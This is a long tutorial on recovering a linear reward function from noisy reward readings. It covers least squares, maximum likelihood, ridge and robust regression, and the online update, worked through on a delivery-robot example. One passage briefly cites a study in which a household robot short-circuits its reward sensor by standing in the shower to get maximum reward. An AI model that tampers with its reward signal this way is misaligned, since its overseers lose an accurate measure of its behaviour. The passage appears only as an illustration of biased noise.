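# Recovering a linear reward function from noisy reward observations: maximum likelihood, least squares and the online update

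## The problem: inferring a reward function from observed rewards

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, with higher numbers for better situations. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, this function defines the agent's task, which is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Often the function is unknown, and the agent, or someone studying it, has only a list of situations with a noisy measurement of the reward in each. Recovering the function from that list is a problem of statistical estimation. It becomes much easier if we assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known properties of the situation, because then only the weights are unknown and the problem is linear regression.

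Writing a reward function by hand is difficult. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. A reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither felt able to state the weights. They reported that in practice engineers adjust the function by hand until the behaviour looks right. Collecting scores avoids some of this guesswork, and estimating a function from those scores extends them to situations that nobody has scored.

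### States, actions, rewards and policies

The problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, in which decisions are made one after another under uncertainty. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. For a robot that delivers parcels in an office building, this includes where the robot is and which parcels it carries. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as turning left or putting a parcel down. Each action leads to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the robot got there. "Markov" refers to this condition.

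The *reward function* gives the number that the agent earns at each step. Its inputs vary between papers. Abbeel and Ng let it depend on the state alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) defines it on the state and the action, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) adds the next state. The choice hardly matters for regression, because the known properties can describe any of these inputs.

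A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 arriving in three steps counts as about 1.46. A *trajectory* is the agent's sequence of states and actions, and its *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards along it. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

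### Features and weights

A *feature* is a measured property of a state, an action or an outcome. Stacking d of them gives the feature vector φ, and a linear reward function multiplies each feature by its own weight and adds up the results:

wᵀφ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d.

The weight vector w holds the d unknown numbers. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that attaches a leg to a chair. The features might be the arm's distance from the chair, the angle of the leg and the orientation of the chair. The designer supplies these features in advance, and the robot has to learn which of them the human cares about, and how much.

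For the delivery robot, let φ₁ be the number of parcels delivered on a trip and φ₂ the number of carpets crossed. Suppose the true weights are w = (2, −1), so each parcel adds 2 to the reward and each carpet crossed subtracts 1, because the building's manager would like to keep the carpets clean. Delivering one parcel across one carpet gives a reward of 1. Delivering it across three carpets gives −1, so in that case the robot should not deliver the parcel.

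The linear form is flexible because the reward only has to be linear in the weights. A feature can be any function of the situation, including the square of a speed or a yes-or-no indicator. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 square regions and used one indicator feature per region. The 64 weights then described the reward in all 16,384 cells, with no assumption about how the reward varied from region to region. Each additional feature adds a weight to estimate, however. A more serious limit is that somebody must choose the features beforehand. Mehta and Losey argue that robots will inevitably meet tasks whose relevant features no one programmed in, so they replace the weighted sum with a neural network.

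### Observed rewards and observed behaviour

Numerical rewards can come from the environment, such as a game score or sensor output, or from people, who may press a button while an agent works or rate its behaviour afterwards. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) lists such scalar evaluations and ratings as forms of human feedback, along with preferences, in which a person says which of two behaviours is better, and demonstrations, in which a person performs the task without giving any reward values.

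Learning a reward function from demonstrations or other observed behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The learner watches an agent act, assumes that it acts roughly well by its own standards, and looks for a reward function that would explain its behaviour. Much of the literature on linear reward functions addresses this problem, and several of its conclusions do not carry over to the case where the learner observes rewards instead of behaviour.

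A single trip illustrates the difference. Suppose the delivery robot could have stayed where it was, for a reward of zero, but instead crossed one carpet to deliver one parcel. If it chose well, then w₁ + w₂ is at least zero. The true weights (2, −1) satisfy that condition, but so do (200, −100), (1, 5), which rewards crossing carpets, and (0, 0), which gives every trip a reward of zero. Suppose instead that the learner receives a reward reading of 0.8 for the same trip. Then w₁ + w₂ must be near 0.8, which rules out (200, −100) and (1, 5) unless the noise is very large.

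Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell encountered this ambiguity in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which gave the first algorithms for the inverse problem. They worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and the set is large. It always contains the function that is zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. Ng and Russell used heuristics to choose among the candidates. They preferred rewards that make the observed action beat the next best one by a wide margin, and they penalized large rewards.

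Linear rewards became standard in this work largely for computational reasons. A policy is optimal when the rewards satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so when there are few states, linear programming can search for a separate reward for each one. This is not feasible with very many states, or infinitely many. If the reward is written as a weighted sum of d features, only the d weights have to be found, and the search is still a linear programme.

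Abbeel and Ng took the simplification further. If the reward in state s is wᵀφ(s), the expected return of a policy π is

E[Σ γᵗ wᵀφ(sₜ)] = wᵀ E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = wᵀμ(π),

where μ(π), the policy's *feature expectations*, is the discounted total of each feature that the policy can expect to accumulate. A delivery policy that accumulates 5 parcels and 3 carpets in this sense has a value of 2 × 5 − 3 = 7. It follows that a learner can copy an expert's performance without knowing the weights. If its feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, and w has length at most 1, then the two policies' values differ by at most ε, whatever w is. Their algorithm searches for such a policy, and they say plainly that it does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function. For an apprentice driver this is no loss. For someone who wants to know the weights, it means that the method can succeed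 completely and leave the question open.

Economists also came to use linear reward functions, in their case to infer people's preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this branch of econometrics with the machine-learning work. A reward that is linear in its parameters saves a great deal of computation in econometrics too. With K features, one of the standard estimators solves K + 1 systems of equations once, at the start, while an older method solves the whole decision problem again for every trial value of the parameters.

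More behaviour of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. Pick any function Φ of the state and replace each reward R(s, a, s′) by

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory the added terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀), a constant fixed by the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policies are unchanged, and an observer cannot distinguish the two reward functions from any amount of optimal behaviour. A reward function is *identifiable* from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. Reward functions are generally not identifiable from behaviour in a single environment. Skalse and colleagues show that this ambiguity is often harmless if the goal is only to find an optimal policy for the environment that produced the data. It begins to matter when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust note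 that reward functions that explain the same behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once actions lead to different places, as they would if the delivery robot moved to another building.

Reward observations are much more informative in this respect, because the transformation above changes the individual rewards. Without noise, one reading from a trip with one parcel and no carpet and another from a trip with one carpet and no parcel would determine both of the robot's weights, including their scale. But if every trip involved exactly one parcel and one carpet, even unlimited data would reveal only the sum w₁ + w₂.

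### What a reward reading measures

One can object that this comparison is too favourable to the observed-reward case, because nobody ever observes a reward function. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay introducing a programme of research on these questions, says that reward functions are "not directly observable in any type of data", and that every method for learning them has to assume how the data relate to the reward. This is as true of numbers as of behaviour. If a trainer gives the robot 2.2 for a delivery, we still have to assume that the number tracks what the delivery was worth. The field's terminology can obscure this assumption. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that some texts on reinforcement learning treat the reward signal and the reward function as identical, while others treat the signal as limited and perhaps distorted information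 about a true reward function that defines the real goals. There is something hidden to infer only on the second reading. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) goes further and treats even a reward function that a designer has written out in full as only evidence of what the designer wants.

The objection is correct, and a theorem supports it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers an agent that sees an observed reward in each state but is judged by a true reward, with both between 0 and 1. If nothing restricts how the two are related, then for every world in which the true reward of a state is R, there is another in which it is 1 − R and the distortion is changed so that the agent observes the same rewards. The better the agent does in the first world, the worse it does in the second. Its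 worst-case shortfall against an agent that knows the true reward is therefore at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have. For the delivery robot, a reading of −0.9 for crossing a carpet is good evidence that crossing carpets is bad, unless the trainer has reversed the scale, and the readings alone can't rule that out. Everitt and colleagues conclude that one has to specify precisely how the observed reward is related to the true one.

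The noise model does this for the regression problem. It states that each reward observation is

r = wᵀφ + ε,

where the error ε has mean zero and the same variance σ² every time, and is independent from one observation to the next. The mean of zero does most of the work. It rules out the upside-down trainer, and it means that repeated readings of the same situation average out to its true reward. Independence governs how fast this happens: the typical error of an average of n readings is σ/√n, so a hundred readings are ten times as accurate as one. The constant variance means that no reading deserves more trust than another.

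How believable the noise model is depends on where the observed rewards come from. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) lists measurement artefacts, imperfect annotators and automated verification systems as causes of noisy rewards, and some of these will err in one direction more than the other. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Averaging cannot correct this error because the reading is the same every time. The error is a bias, and the noise model assumes that the observed rewards have none.

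The table below shows the delivery robot's data under the model. The learner has the two feature columns and the observed rewards, but not the last two columns.

| Trip | Parcels φ₁ | Carpets φ₂ | Observed reward r | True reward wᵀφ | Error ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −1 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.1 | 3 | +0.1 |

The feature columns together form the *design matrix* Φ, with one row per observation. Each row gives an equation in w₁ and w₂, but no pair of weights satisfies all four equations. The first two trips alone give the weights (2.2, −0.9), which predict a reward of 1.3 for the third trip, where the robot received 0.8. The last two trips alone give (2.3, −1.5), which makes the penalty for a carpet two-thirds larger. Any estimate must therefore leave some errors, and the learner needs a rule for distributing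 them. If the noise ε is also Gaussian (normally distributed), the most likely weights are those with the smallest sum of squared errors. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) states this result for reward models in general.

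## Maximum likelihood and least squares, from Gauss onward

Around 1800, astronomers faced a larger version of the delivery robot's problem. Six numbers determine a planet's orbit, and a few observations are enough to compute them. But each observation contains an error, so different selections of observations give different orbits. In 1805 Adrien-Marie Legendre published a rule that uses all the observations by choosing the orbit that minimises the sum of squared differences between the observed and computed positions. *The Method of Least Squares*, an annotated list of the historical arguments for this rule, remarks that it was easy to apply but had no theoretical foundation.

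Carl Friedrich Gauss supplied one in 1809. He also called the method his own and dated his use of it to 1795, which angered Legendre. Stigler (1981), in *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares*, argues, though not conclusively, that Gauss probably had the method well before Legendre. Gauss became famous for predicting in 1801 where the lost asteroid Ceres would reappear, but Abdulle and Wanner (2002), in *200 years of least squares method*, conclude that he fitted that orbit to three observations at a time and turned to least squares only after astronomers had found Ceres again.

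Gauss's argument began with a common habit. People who measure one quantity several times under the same conditions take the average. Gauss asked which law of error would make the average the most probable value. Let f(ε) be the probability density of an error ε, and let g be the slope of log f. At the most probable value, the g's of all the errors add up to zero. Now suppose that one of n readings lies (n − 1)N above the average and the other n − 1 readings each lie N below it. If the average is the most probable value, then

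g((n − 1)N) + (n − 1)g(−N) = 0,

so the ratio g(x)/x is the same at x = (n − 1)N as at x = −N. This has to hold for every n and N, which forces g(x) to be a constant times x. Then log f(ε) is a constant minus a multiple of ε², and f is the bell-shaped normal, or Gaussian, curve.

Critics have called this circular, because Gauss derived the normal curve from the use of averages, and the curve is then used to justify averages. But Gauss was open about the fact that he was looking for the law implied by accepted practice. He thought that nobody could know the true law of errors in advance.

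### From one observation to the normal equations

Under the Gaussian noise model, adding wᵀφ to the error only moves the centre of the bell curve, so the density of observation i is

p(rᵢ | w) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(rᵢ − wᵀφᵢ)² / (2σ²)).

Because the errors are independent, the density of all n rewards together is the product

L(w) = ∏ᵢ 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(rᵢ − wᵀφᵢ)² / (2σ²)).

Once the rewards are in hand, we can hold them fixed and vary w. Statisticians then call L(w) the *likelihood*, and the maximum-likelihood weights are the ones that make it largest. Taking the logarithm leaves the position of the maximum unchanged and turns the product into a sum:

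log L(w) = −n log(σ√(2π)) − (1/(2σ²)) Σᵢ (rᵢ − wᵀφᵢ)².

The first term does not contain w, so we can drop it. The second is a sum of squares multiplied by −1/(2σ²), which is negative and does not contain w either. The likelihood is therefore largest where

S(w) = Σᵢ (rᵢ − wᵀφᵢ)²

is smallest. This is the least-squares rule.

To find the minimum, set the derivative of S with respect to each weight to zero. This gives Σᵢ (rᵢ − wᵀφᵢ)φᵢ = 0. If we stack the rewards in a vector r, the same condition reads Φᵀ(r − Φw) = 0, or

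ΦᵀΦw = Φᵀr.

These are the *normal equations*, where "normal" means perpendicular and has nothing to do with the normal distribution: the vector of residuals, r − Φw, is at right angles to every feature column. As long as no column of Φ is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have exactly one solution,

ŵ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀr.

The right angle also proves that this is a minimum. By Pythagoras, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows, any other weights b have

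S(b) = S(ŵ) + ‖Φ(ŵ − b)‖²,

and the last term is never negative. A learner can also approach the same minimum in small gradient steps, but here the formula gives it at once.

### The delivery robot's weights

Multiplying out the feature columns and observed rewards of the robot's four trips gives

ΦᵀΦ = [[6, 3], [3, 3]] and Φᵀr = (9.2, 3.0),

so the normal equations are

6w₁ + 3w₂ = 9.2
3w₁ + 3w₂ = 3.0.

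Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 3w₁ = 6.2, so w₁ = 2.07 and w₂ = −1.07. The true weights are 2 and −1. The residuals on the four trips are +0.13, +0.17, −0.20 and +0.03.

Any two trips alone would have given weights that fit them exactly, and the least-squares weights are an average of these solutions. *Linear Model and Extensions* states the general result, named after Carl Jacobi. With d features, the least-squares weights are an average of the solutions from every possible set of d observations, where each solution's share is proportional to the squared determinant of its set's feature rows. With two features, the determinant is the area of the parallelogram that the two feature vectors span.

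| Trips | Weights that fit both trips exactly | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (2.2, −0.9) | 1/9 |
| 1 and 3 | (2.2, −1.4) | 1/9 |
| 1 and 4 | (2.2, −1.3) | 1/9 |
| 2 and 3 | (1.7, −0.9) | 1/9 |
| 2 and 4 | (2.0, −0.9) | 4/9 |
| 3 and 4 | (2.3, −1.5) | 1/9 |

Trips 2 and 4 count four times as much as any other pair. Both have a carpet, but one has no parcels and the other has two, so the difference between their rewards is twice the parcel weight w₁, and solving for w₁ halves any noise in that difference.

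### Estimating the noise variance

The variance σ² had no influence on these weights. It controls how steeply the likelihood falls on either side of its peak, but the peak stays in the same place. Gauss, in *On the determination of the precision of observations*, made this point in 1816 about his own constant h, which equals 1/(σ√2): one can find the most likely values without knowing it. He then estimated it anyway, by maximum likelihood. In modern notation, we put ŵ into the log-likelihood and set its derivative with respect to σ² to zero:

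−n/(2σ²) + S(ŵ)/(2σ⁴) = 0, so σ̂² = S(ŵ)/n.

The estimate of the noise variance is the average squared residual. Gauss tried several formulas for the spread of errors and found this one the most efficient when the errors are normal. He calculated that applying it to 100 errors is as reliable as averaging the absolute sizes of 114 errors, or taking the median absolute size of about 249.

The robot's squared residuals add up to 0.0867, so σ̂² = 0.0217. At that variance, the observed rewards are about 1,700 times as likely under the fitted weights as under (2.2, −0.9), the weights from the first two trips alone. They are only 1.4 times as likely under the fitted weights as under the true ones, so these data are weak evidence for one over the other.

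The estimate σ̂² is too low on average because least squares chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors. The true weights are among the candidates, so the fitted sum can never be larger than theirs. Here the fitted weights give 0.0867 and the true weights give 0.10. Stanford's *CS109 Lecture 25 Worksheet* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model with as many parameters as data points fits them all exactly and the estimated noise variance is zero. Fitting the robot's two weights to only two trips would have this result.

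The expected square of residual i is σ²(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = φᵢᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ is the observation's *leverage*, a measure of how closely the fit follows that observation's own reward. The leverages of the four trips are 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3, which add up to 2, the number of weights. In general they add up to d, so the expected sum of squared residuals is (n − d)σ². Dividing that sum by n therefore gives (n − d)σ²/n on average, which is too small, and dividing by n − d removes the bias. For the robot this gives 0.0867/2 = 0.0433. The actual errors have a mean square of 0.025, so the corrected estimate is too high on these four trips. The correction is right only on average, and with only two more trips than weights, a single estimate can be far from σ².

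### How accurate are the weights?

Substituting r = Φw + ε into the solution gives

ŵ = w + (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀε.

The estimate is the true weight vector plus a weighted sum of the errors. If the errors have mean zero, then ŵ has mean w, which is what statisticians mean by *unbiased*. If the errors also have equal variances and are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix of ŵ is σ²(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹. For the robot,

(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ = [[1/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]].

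With σ² = 0.0433, the variances are 0.0144 and 0.0289. Their square roots are the *standard errors*, the typical sizes of the estimation errors. These are 0.12 for the parcel weight and 0.17 for the carpet weight. Both estimates are within one standard error of the true weights. The carpet weight is less certain because no trip crossed more than one carpet, while one trip delivered two parcels.

The off-diagonal entries are negative, so the two estimation errors tend to have opposite signs (their correlation is −0.71). Trips 3 and 4 involve both features, so a parcel weight that is slightly too high can offset a carpet weight that is slightly too low. For a delivery of one parcel across three carpets, the true reward is −1 and the fitted weights predict −1.13. The standard error of that prediction is 0.43, because any error in the carpet weight is multiplied by three. With only two degrees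 of freedom left for estimating σ², the usual 95% interval runs from about −3.0 to +0.7, so four trips are not enough to settle whether the robot should make the delivery.

The rewards do not appear in (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, so one can calculate how much a new observation would help before collecting it. If σ² is 0.0433, sending the robot across three carpets with no parcel would reduce the standard error of the carpet weight from 0.17 to 0.06. Repeating all four trips 25 times would reduce it to 0.03, but that would take a hundred trips in total.

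### Prior beliefs and ridge regression

Maximum likelihood treats weights of 2 and 2,000 as equally plausible before any data arrive. Gauss made the same assumption explicitly in 1809. A designer often knows better, and can express this with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the weights that describes what one believes before seeing the rewards. Suppose that each weight independently has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ². Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, so the logarithm of the result is

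constant − (1/(2σ²)) Σᵢ (rᵢ − wᵀφᵢ)² − (1/(2τ²)) Σⱼ wⱼ².

Multiplying by −2σ² turns the maximum into a minimum. The most probable weights are those that minimise

Σᵢ (rᵢ − wᵀφᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ², with λ = σ²/τ².

This is *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared length of w. Its solution is

ŵ = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀr,

where I is the identity matrix. The noise variance does matter here, because λ weighs the noise in the rewards against the spread of the prior. Noisy rewards or a confident prior give a strong pull towards zero. As τ² grows without limit, λ falls to zero and ordinary least squares returns.

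With σ² = 0.0433 and a prior variance of 1, λ is 0.0433 and the robot's weights become (2.02, −1.01). They are closer to the truth than before, partly by luck, because the noise had pushed both estimates away from zero. A prior variance of 0.0433 makes λ equal to 1 and the weights (1.46, −0.35), so the carpet penalty shrinks by two-thirds. This prior assumes that the weights are typically around 0.2 in size, and four trips don't provide enough data to fully overcome it.

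Ridge regression adds some bias but reduces variance, which can help when there are few observations per weight. Unlike least squares, its predictions depend on the units of the features. If the designer measured carpet in centimetres rather than metres, the least-squares weight would shrink by a factor of 100 and every prediction would stay the same. The ridge penalty on that weight would shrink by a factor of 10,000, so the prior would hardly restrain it. Designers therefore usually rescale the features before applying a common penalty.

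### What remains true without the bell curve

Maximum likelihood gives least squares only if the noise is assumed to be Gaussian, but there are other reasons to use least squares, and Gauss came to prefer one of them. The Stanford worksheet therefore goes too far when it tells students that anyone who minimises squared error is implicitly assuming Gaussian noise.

The usual defence of the normal curve is that many small causes add up to each error. *The Method of Least Squares* records that in 1838 Friedrich Bessel gave examples of errors that do not follow the curve, and found that it is a close approximation when an error has many causes and none dominates. A trainer's scores may not meet that condition. One slip of the finger can outweigh every other cause, and a trainer who can only choose from a few fixed scores can't produce a normal curve. Gaussian noise is also sometimes added to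 make a method work, rather than to describe the rewards. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) estimates long-run returns in problems whose rewards are deterministic. It adds artificial Gaussian noise because its sampling method would not work otherwise, and tries to keep the noise small because more noise makes the approximation worse.

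The derivation of ŵ = w + (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀε did not assume normally distributed errors. Least squares is unbiased whenever the errors have mean zero, and the covariance formula requires only that they also have equal variances and be uncorrelated. In 1823 Gauss proved that, under these conditions, least squares has the smallest variance among all unbiased estimators that are linear in the rewards. This result is now called the *Gauss–Markov theorem*.

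The proof is short. A linear estimator multiplies the rewards by some fixed matrix C, and it is unbiased for every possible w only if CΦ = I. Write C = A + D, where A = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ is the least-squares matrix. Since AΦ is also I, DΦ must be zero. The cross terms between A and D then vanish, and the covariance of the estimator is

σ²(AAᵀ + DDᵀ).

The first part is the covariance of least squares. The second part can only add variance, and it is zero only if D is zero. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the same argument for a straight line. For the robot, one could estimate the parcel weight from trip 1 alone and the carpet weight from trip 2 alone. This estimator is linear and unbiased, but both of its variances are σ², compared with σ²/3 and 2σ²/3 for least squares.

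The theorem covers only linear, unbiased estimators, so it excludes ridge regression, which is biased. If the noise is Gaussian, we can drop the restriction to linear estimators, since no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance than least squares. For other noise, this depends on which estimators we allow in the comparison. In 2022 the econometrician Bruce Hansen published a proof that the theorem holds without the restriction to linear estimators. Lei and Wooldridge (2022), in *What Estimators Are Unbiased For Linear Models?*, and others objected that Hansen had required the competing estimators to be unbiased under every linear model with finite variances. Only linear estimators meet that requirement, so his original result restated the old one. He later added versions that do allow nonlinear estimators. If an estimator only has to be unbiased when the errors are independent and share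 one distribution, some nonlinear estimators can have a smaller variance than least squares. According to Lei and Wooldridge, Theodore Anderson showed in 1962 that adding suitable quadratic terms in the observations can reduce the variance for some non-Gaussian errors.

### Other kinds of noise

If we know the shape of the noise, we can repeat the derivation with a different density. The maximum-likelihood weights then minimise the following sums, where zᵢ = rᵢ − wᵀφᵢ is the error.

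| Noise | Sum to minimise | Effect of a very large error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equal variances | Σ zᵢ² | Pull on the weights grows in proportion |
| Gaussian, variance σᵢ² for observation i | Σ zᵢ²/σᵢ² | The same, scaled by the observation's precision |
| Laplace, density proportional to exp(−\|z\|/b) | Σ \|zᵢ\| | Pull stays constant |
| Student's t, ν degrees of freedom, scale s | Σ log(1 + zᵢ²/(νs²)) | Pull fades towards zero |

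Unequal variances need the smallest change, which is to divide each reward and its feature vector by σᵢ. This makes the variances equal, and least squares then applies to the rescaled data. If the trainer had watched trip 4 from a distance and made errors twice the usual size, that trip would get a quarter of the usual weight and the estimate would become (2.05, −1.07). Alexander Aitken extended the Gauss–Markov theorem in 1935 to errors that are unequal or correlated, as when a trainer's mood carries over from one trip to the next. His method requires the covariance matrix of the errors up to a constant factor, and in practice one often has to guess it. Ordinary least squares still gives an unbiased estimate in these cases, but the standard errors will be wrong.

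Laplace noise has a sharper peak than Gaussian noise and heavier tails, so large errors are less surprising. Suppose that the trainer leaves out a decimal point and enters 8 for trip 3 instead of 0.8. Least squares now gives (2.07, 1.33), so a single typing error has turned the penalty for crossing carpets into a reward. Minimising the sum of absolute errors gives a carpet weight of −0.9 and a parcel weight anywhere between 2.0 and 2.2. (With so few trips, the minimum is a whole line segment. The same happens with the original data.)

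This protection can fail. If the trainer makes the same slip on trip 4 and enters 31 instead of 3.1, every parcel weight from 2.2 to about 16 minimizes the sum of absolute errors. Trip 4 has high leverage because its feature vector is unusual, and such an observation can pull the fit towards itself even when the method limits its influence.

Peter Huber proposed a widely used compromise in 1964, in which the penalty is quadratic for small errors and grows in proportion to the size of large ones. It keeps most of the efficiency of least squares when the noise is nearly Gaussian. Some such remedy is essential when the noise has very heavy tails. The Cauchy distribution, which is Student's t with one degree of freedom, has no mean or variance, and the average of a thousand Cauchy readings varies as much as a single reading. Laplace argued in 1810 that least squares is justified for any law of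 error given enough observations, but the Cauchy distribution is the standard counterexample.

Robust methods can also discard real information about the reward. Suppose that a trainer's scores are 0.1 too high nine times out of ten and 0.9 too low the tenth time. These errors have mean zero, so the average of many scores for the same trip approaches its true reward. Minimising the absolute errors instead gives the median, which will be 0.1 too high with enough scores. The problem is worse if the reward itself varies. If one trip in a hundred ends with the robot falling down the stairs, the very low reward for that trip belongs in the expected reward, and a loss function that downweights it as an outlier will make the stairs look safer than they are.

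### Why the mean matters more than the shape

Non-Gaussian noise with mean zero usually costs some efficiency, which more data can make up for as long as the variance is finite. Noise with a non-zero mean is harder to deal with. If the errors on the n observations have means b = (b₁, …, bₙ), the expected estimate is

w + (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀb.

If the trainer adds 0.5 to every score, the robot's expected weights become (2.17, −0.67), and they stay there however many times it repeats the four trips.

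A designer can correct for a constant bias like this by adding a feature that always equals 1. Its weight, the *intercept*, absorbs the extra 0.5 and leaves the other two weights unbiased. But the true reward may contain a constant too, and as Stanford's worksheet points out, the designer can't use the data to tell the two constants apart. The robot could then rank its trips correctly and still be unable to determine whether the worst is better than staying put, which earns a reward of zero.

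A bias that is linear in the features does more damage. If the trainer adds 0.5 to the reward for each parcel delivered, then b is 0.5 times the parcel column, and the expected estimate of the parcel weight is 2.5. The residuals are the same as they would have been with an impartial trainer, so no plot or test of them can reveal the bias. More trips would reduce the standard error, but the estimate would still be centred on 2.5.

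## The online update, 1950 to the present

The least-squares formula takes all the observations at once. A robot at work receives its rewards one trip at a time, and it would help to have an estimate after each trip without storing the earlier ones and solving the normal equations again. The likelihood of a single observation is enough for this. Under the Gaussian noise model, its negative logarithm is

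−log p(r | w) = (r − wᵀφ)²/(2σ²) + constant,

and the gradient of this with respect to w is

−(r − wᵀφ)φ/σ².

Moving along the gradient makes the observed reward less likely, so the learner takes a step of size η in the opposite direction. The noise variance only rescales the step. Writing α for η/σ² gives

w ← w + α(r − wᵀφ)φ.

This is the *online update*, and α is its *step size*. Psychologists call it the delta rule, engineers call it LMS (least mean squares), and in machine learning it is stochastic gradient descent on the squared error. The bracket is the prediction error. If a trip's reward is higher than the robot predicted, each weight rises in proportion to its feature, so a weight whose feature was zero doesn't change. The learner stores only the d weights and does about 2d multiplications per observation.

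A single step can go badly wrong, but the steps are right on average. Let H be the mean of φφᵀ over the situations the learner meets, and let w* be the weights with the smallest expected squared error. If each observation is an independent draw, the expected change in w is

αH(w* − w),

which is zero only at w*, as long as H is invertible.

### One pass over the robot's trips

Suppose the delivery robot starts with both weights at zero and uses α = 0.25.

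| Trip | Features φ | Predicted reward | Observed reward | Error | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | (0.55, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 | (0.55, −0.225) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.325 | 0.8 | 0.475 | (0.669, −0.106) |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 1.231 | 3.1 | 1.869 | (1.603, 0.361) |

The batch answer is (2.067, −1.067), so after one pass the carpet weight still has the wrong sign. The sign was correct after trip 2, but the reward on trip 4 was much higher than predicted, mainly because the parcel weight was still too low. The update adjusts the weight of every feature present, so it also raised the carpet weight, by half as much as the parcel weight. A second pass over the same trips gives (1.652, −0.129), and ten passes give (2.079, −1.029).

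The fourth step was also too long. Each update multiplies the error on the observation it uses by 1 − α‖φ‖². For trip 4, ‖φ‖² is 5, and the error went from 1.869 to −0.467. A step size of 1/‖φ‖² = 0.2 would have fitted the reward exactly. At 2/‖φ‖² = 0.4, the prediction ends up as far above the reward as it was below, and beyond 0.4 each step increases the error on that observation. With α = 0.5 and weights of zero, trip 4 would turn an error of 3.1 into one of −4.65.

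The same limit governs the distance to the true weights. Without noise, one update changes the squared distance by

−α(2 − α‖φ‖²)(r − wᵀφ)²,

which is never positive if α is below 2/‖φ‖². Keeping α below that limit for the longest feature vector is therefore a safe rule. Exceeding it on one kind of trip need not make the weights diverge, since the other trips may repair the damage.

### Stochastic approximation and Adaline

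The theory of such updates began with a problem that had no features in it. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, imagined an experimenter who sets a level x and observes a noisy response y, whose mean rises with x. The experimenter wants the level at which the mean response equals some target a. One of their examples resembles a dose-finding trial, where each subject either responds or does not, and the aim is to find the dose to which a given fraction responds. Their rule is

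xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + αₙ(a − yₙ).

Robbins and Monro's method raises the level x a little when the response is too low. The modern conditions on the step sizes are that Σαₙ is infinite and Σαₙ² is finite. The first lets x travel any distance from a bad starting point, and the second keeps the total noise added by the steps finite. Steps of 1/n meet both conditions, and Robbins and Monro proved that the mean squared distance to the right level then goes to zero.

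Their proof assumed that responses stay within fixed limits, which excludes Gaussian noise, and they did not know whether finite variance would be enough. Jacob Wolfowitz showed in 1952 that it was. The original paper also presented the method as an alternative to least squares, which assumes a straight line and estimates its coefficients, while the new method finds one point on a curve of unknown shape. The online update uses their method to solve least squares. The unknown "level" is the weight vector, and the target is an expected gradient of zero. In the simplest case, with one feature that always equals 1 and steps of 1/n, the update computes the running average of the rewards, which is also the least-squares answer.

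Bernard Widrow and his student Ted Hoff arrived at the update through engineering. Their paper *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (1960) describes Adaline, a pattern classifier. An operator entered a pattern on a 4 × 4 array of toggle switches, each worth +1 or −1, and set the desired output with another switch. The machine formed a weighted sum of the 16 inputs and a constant. The operator read the error off a meter and turned each of the 17 weight knobs far enough to remove one seventeenth of the error.

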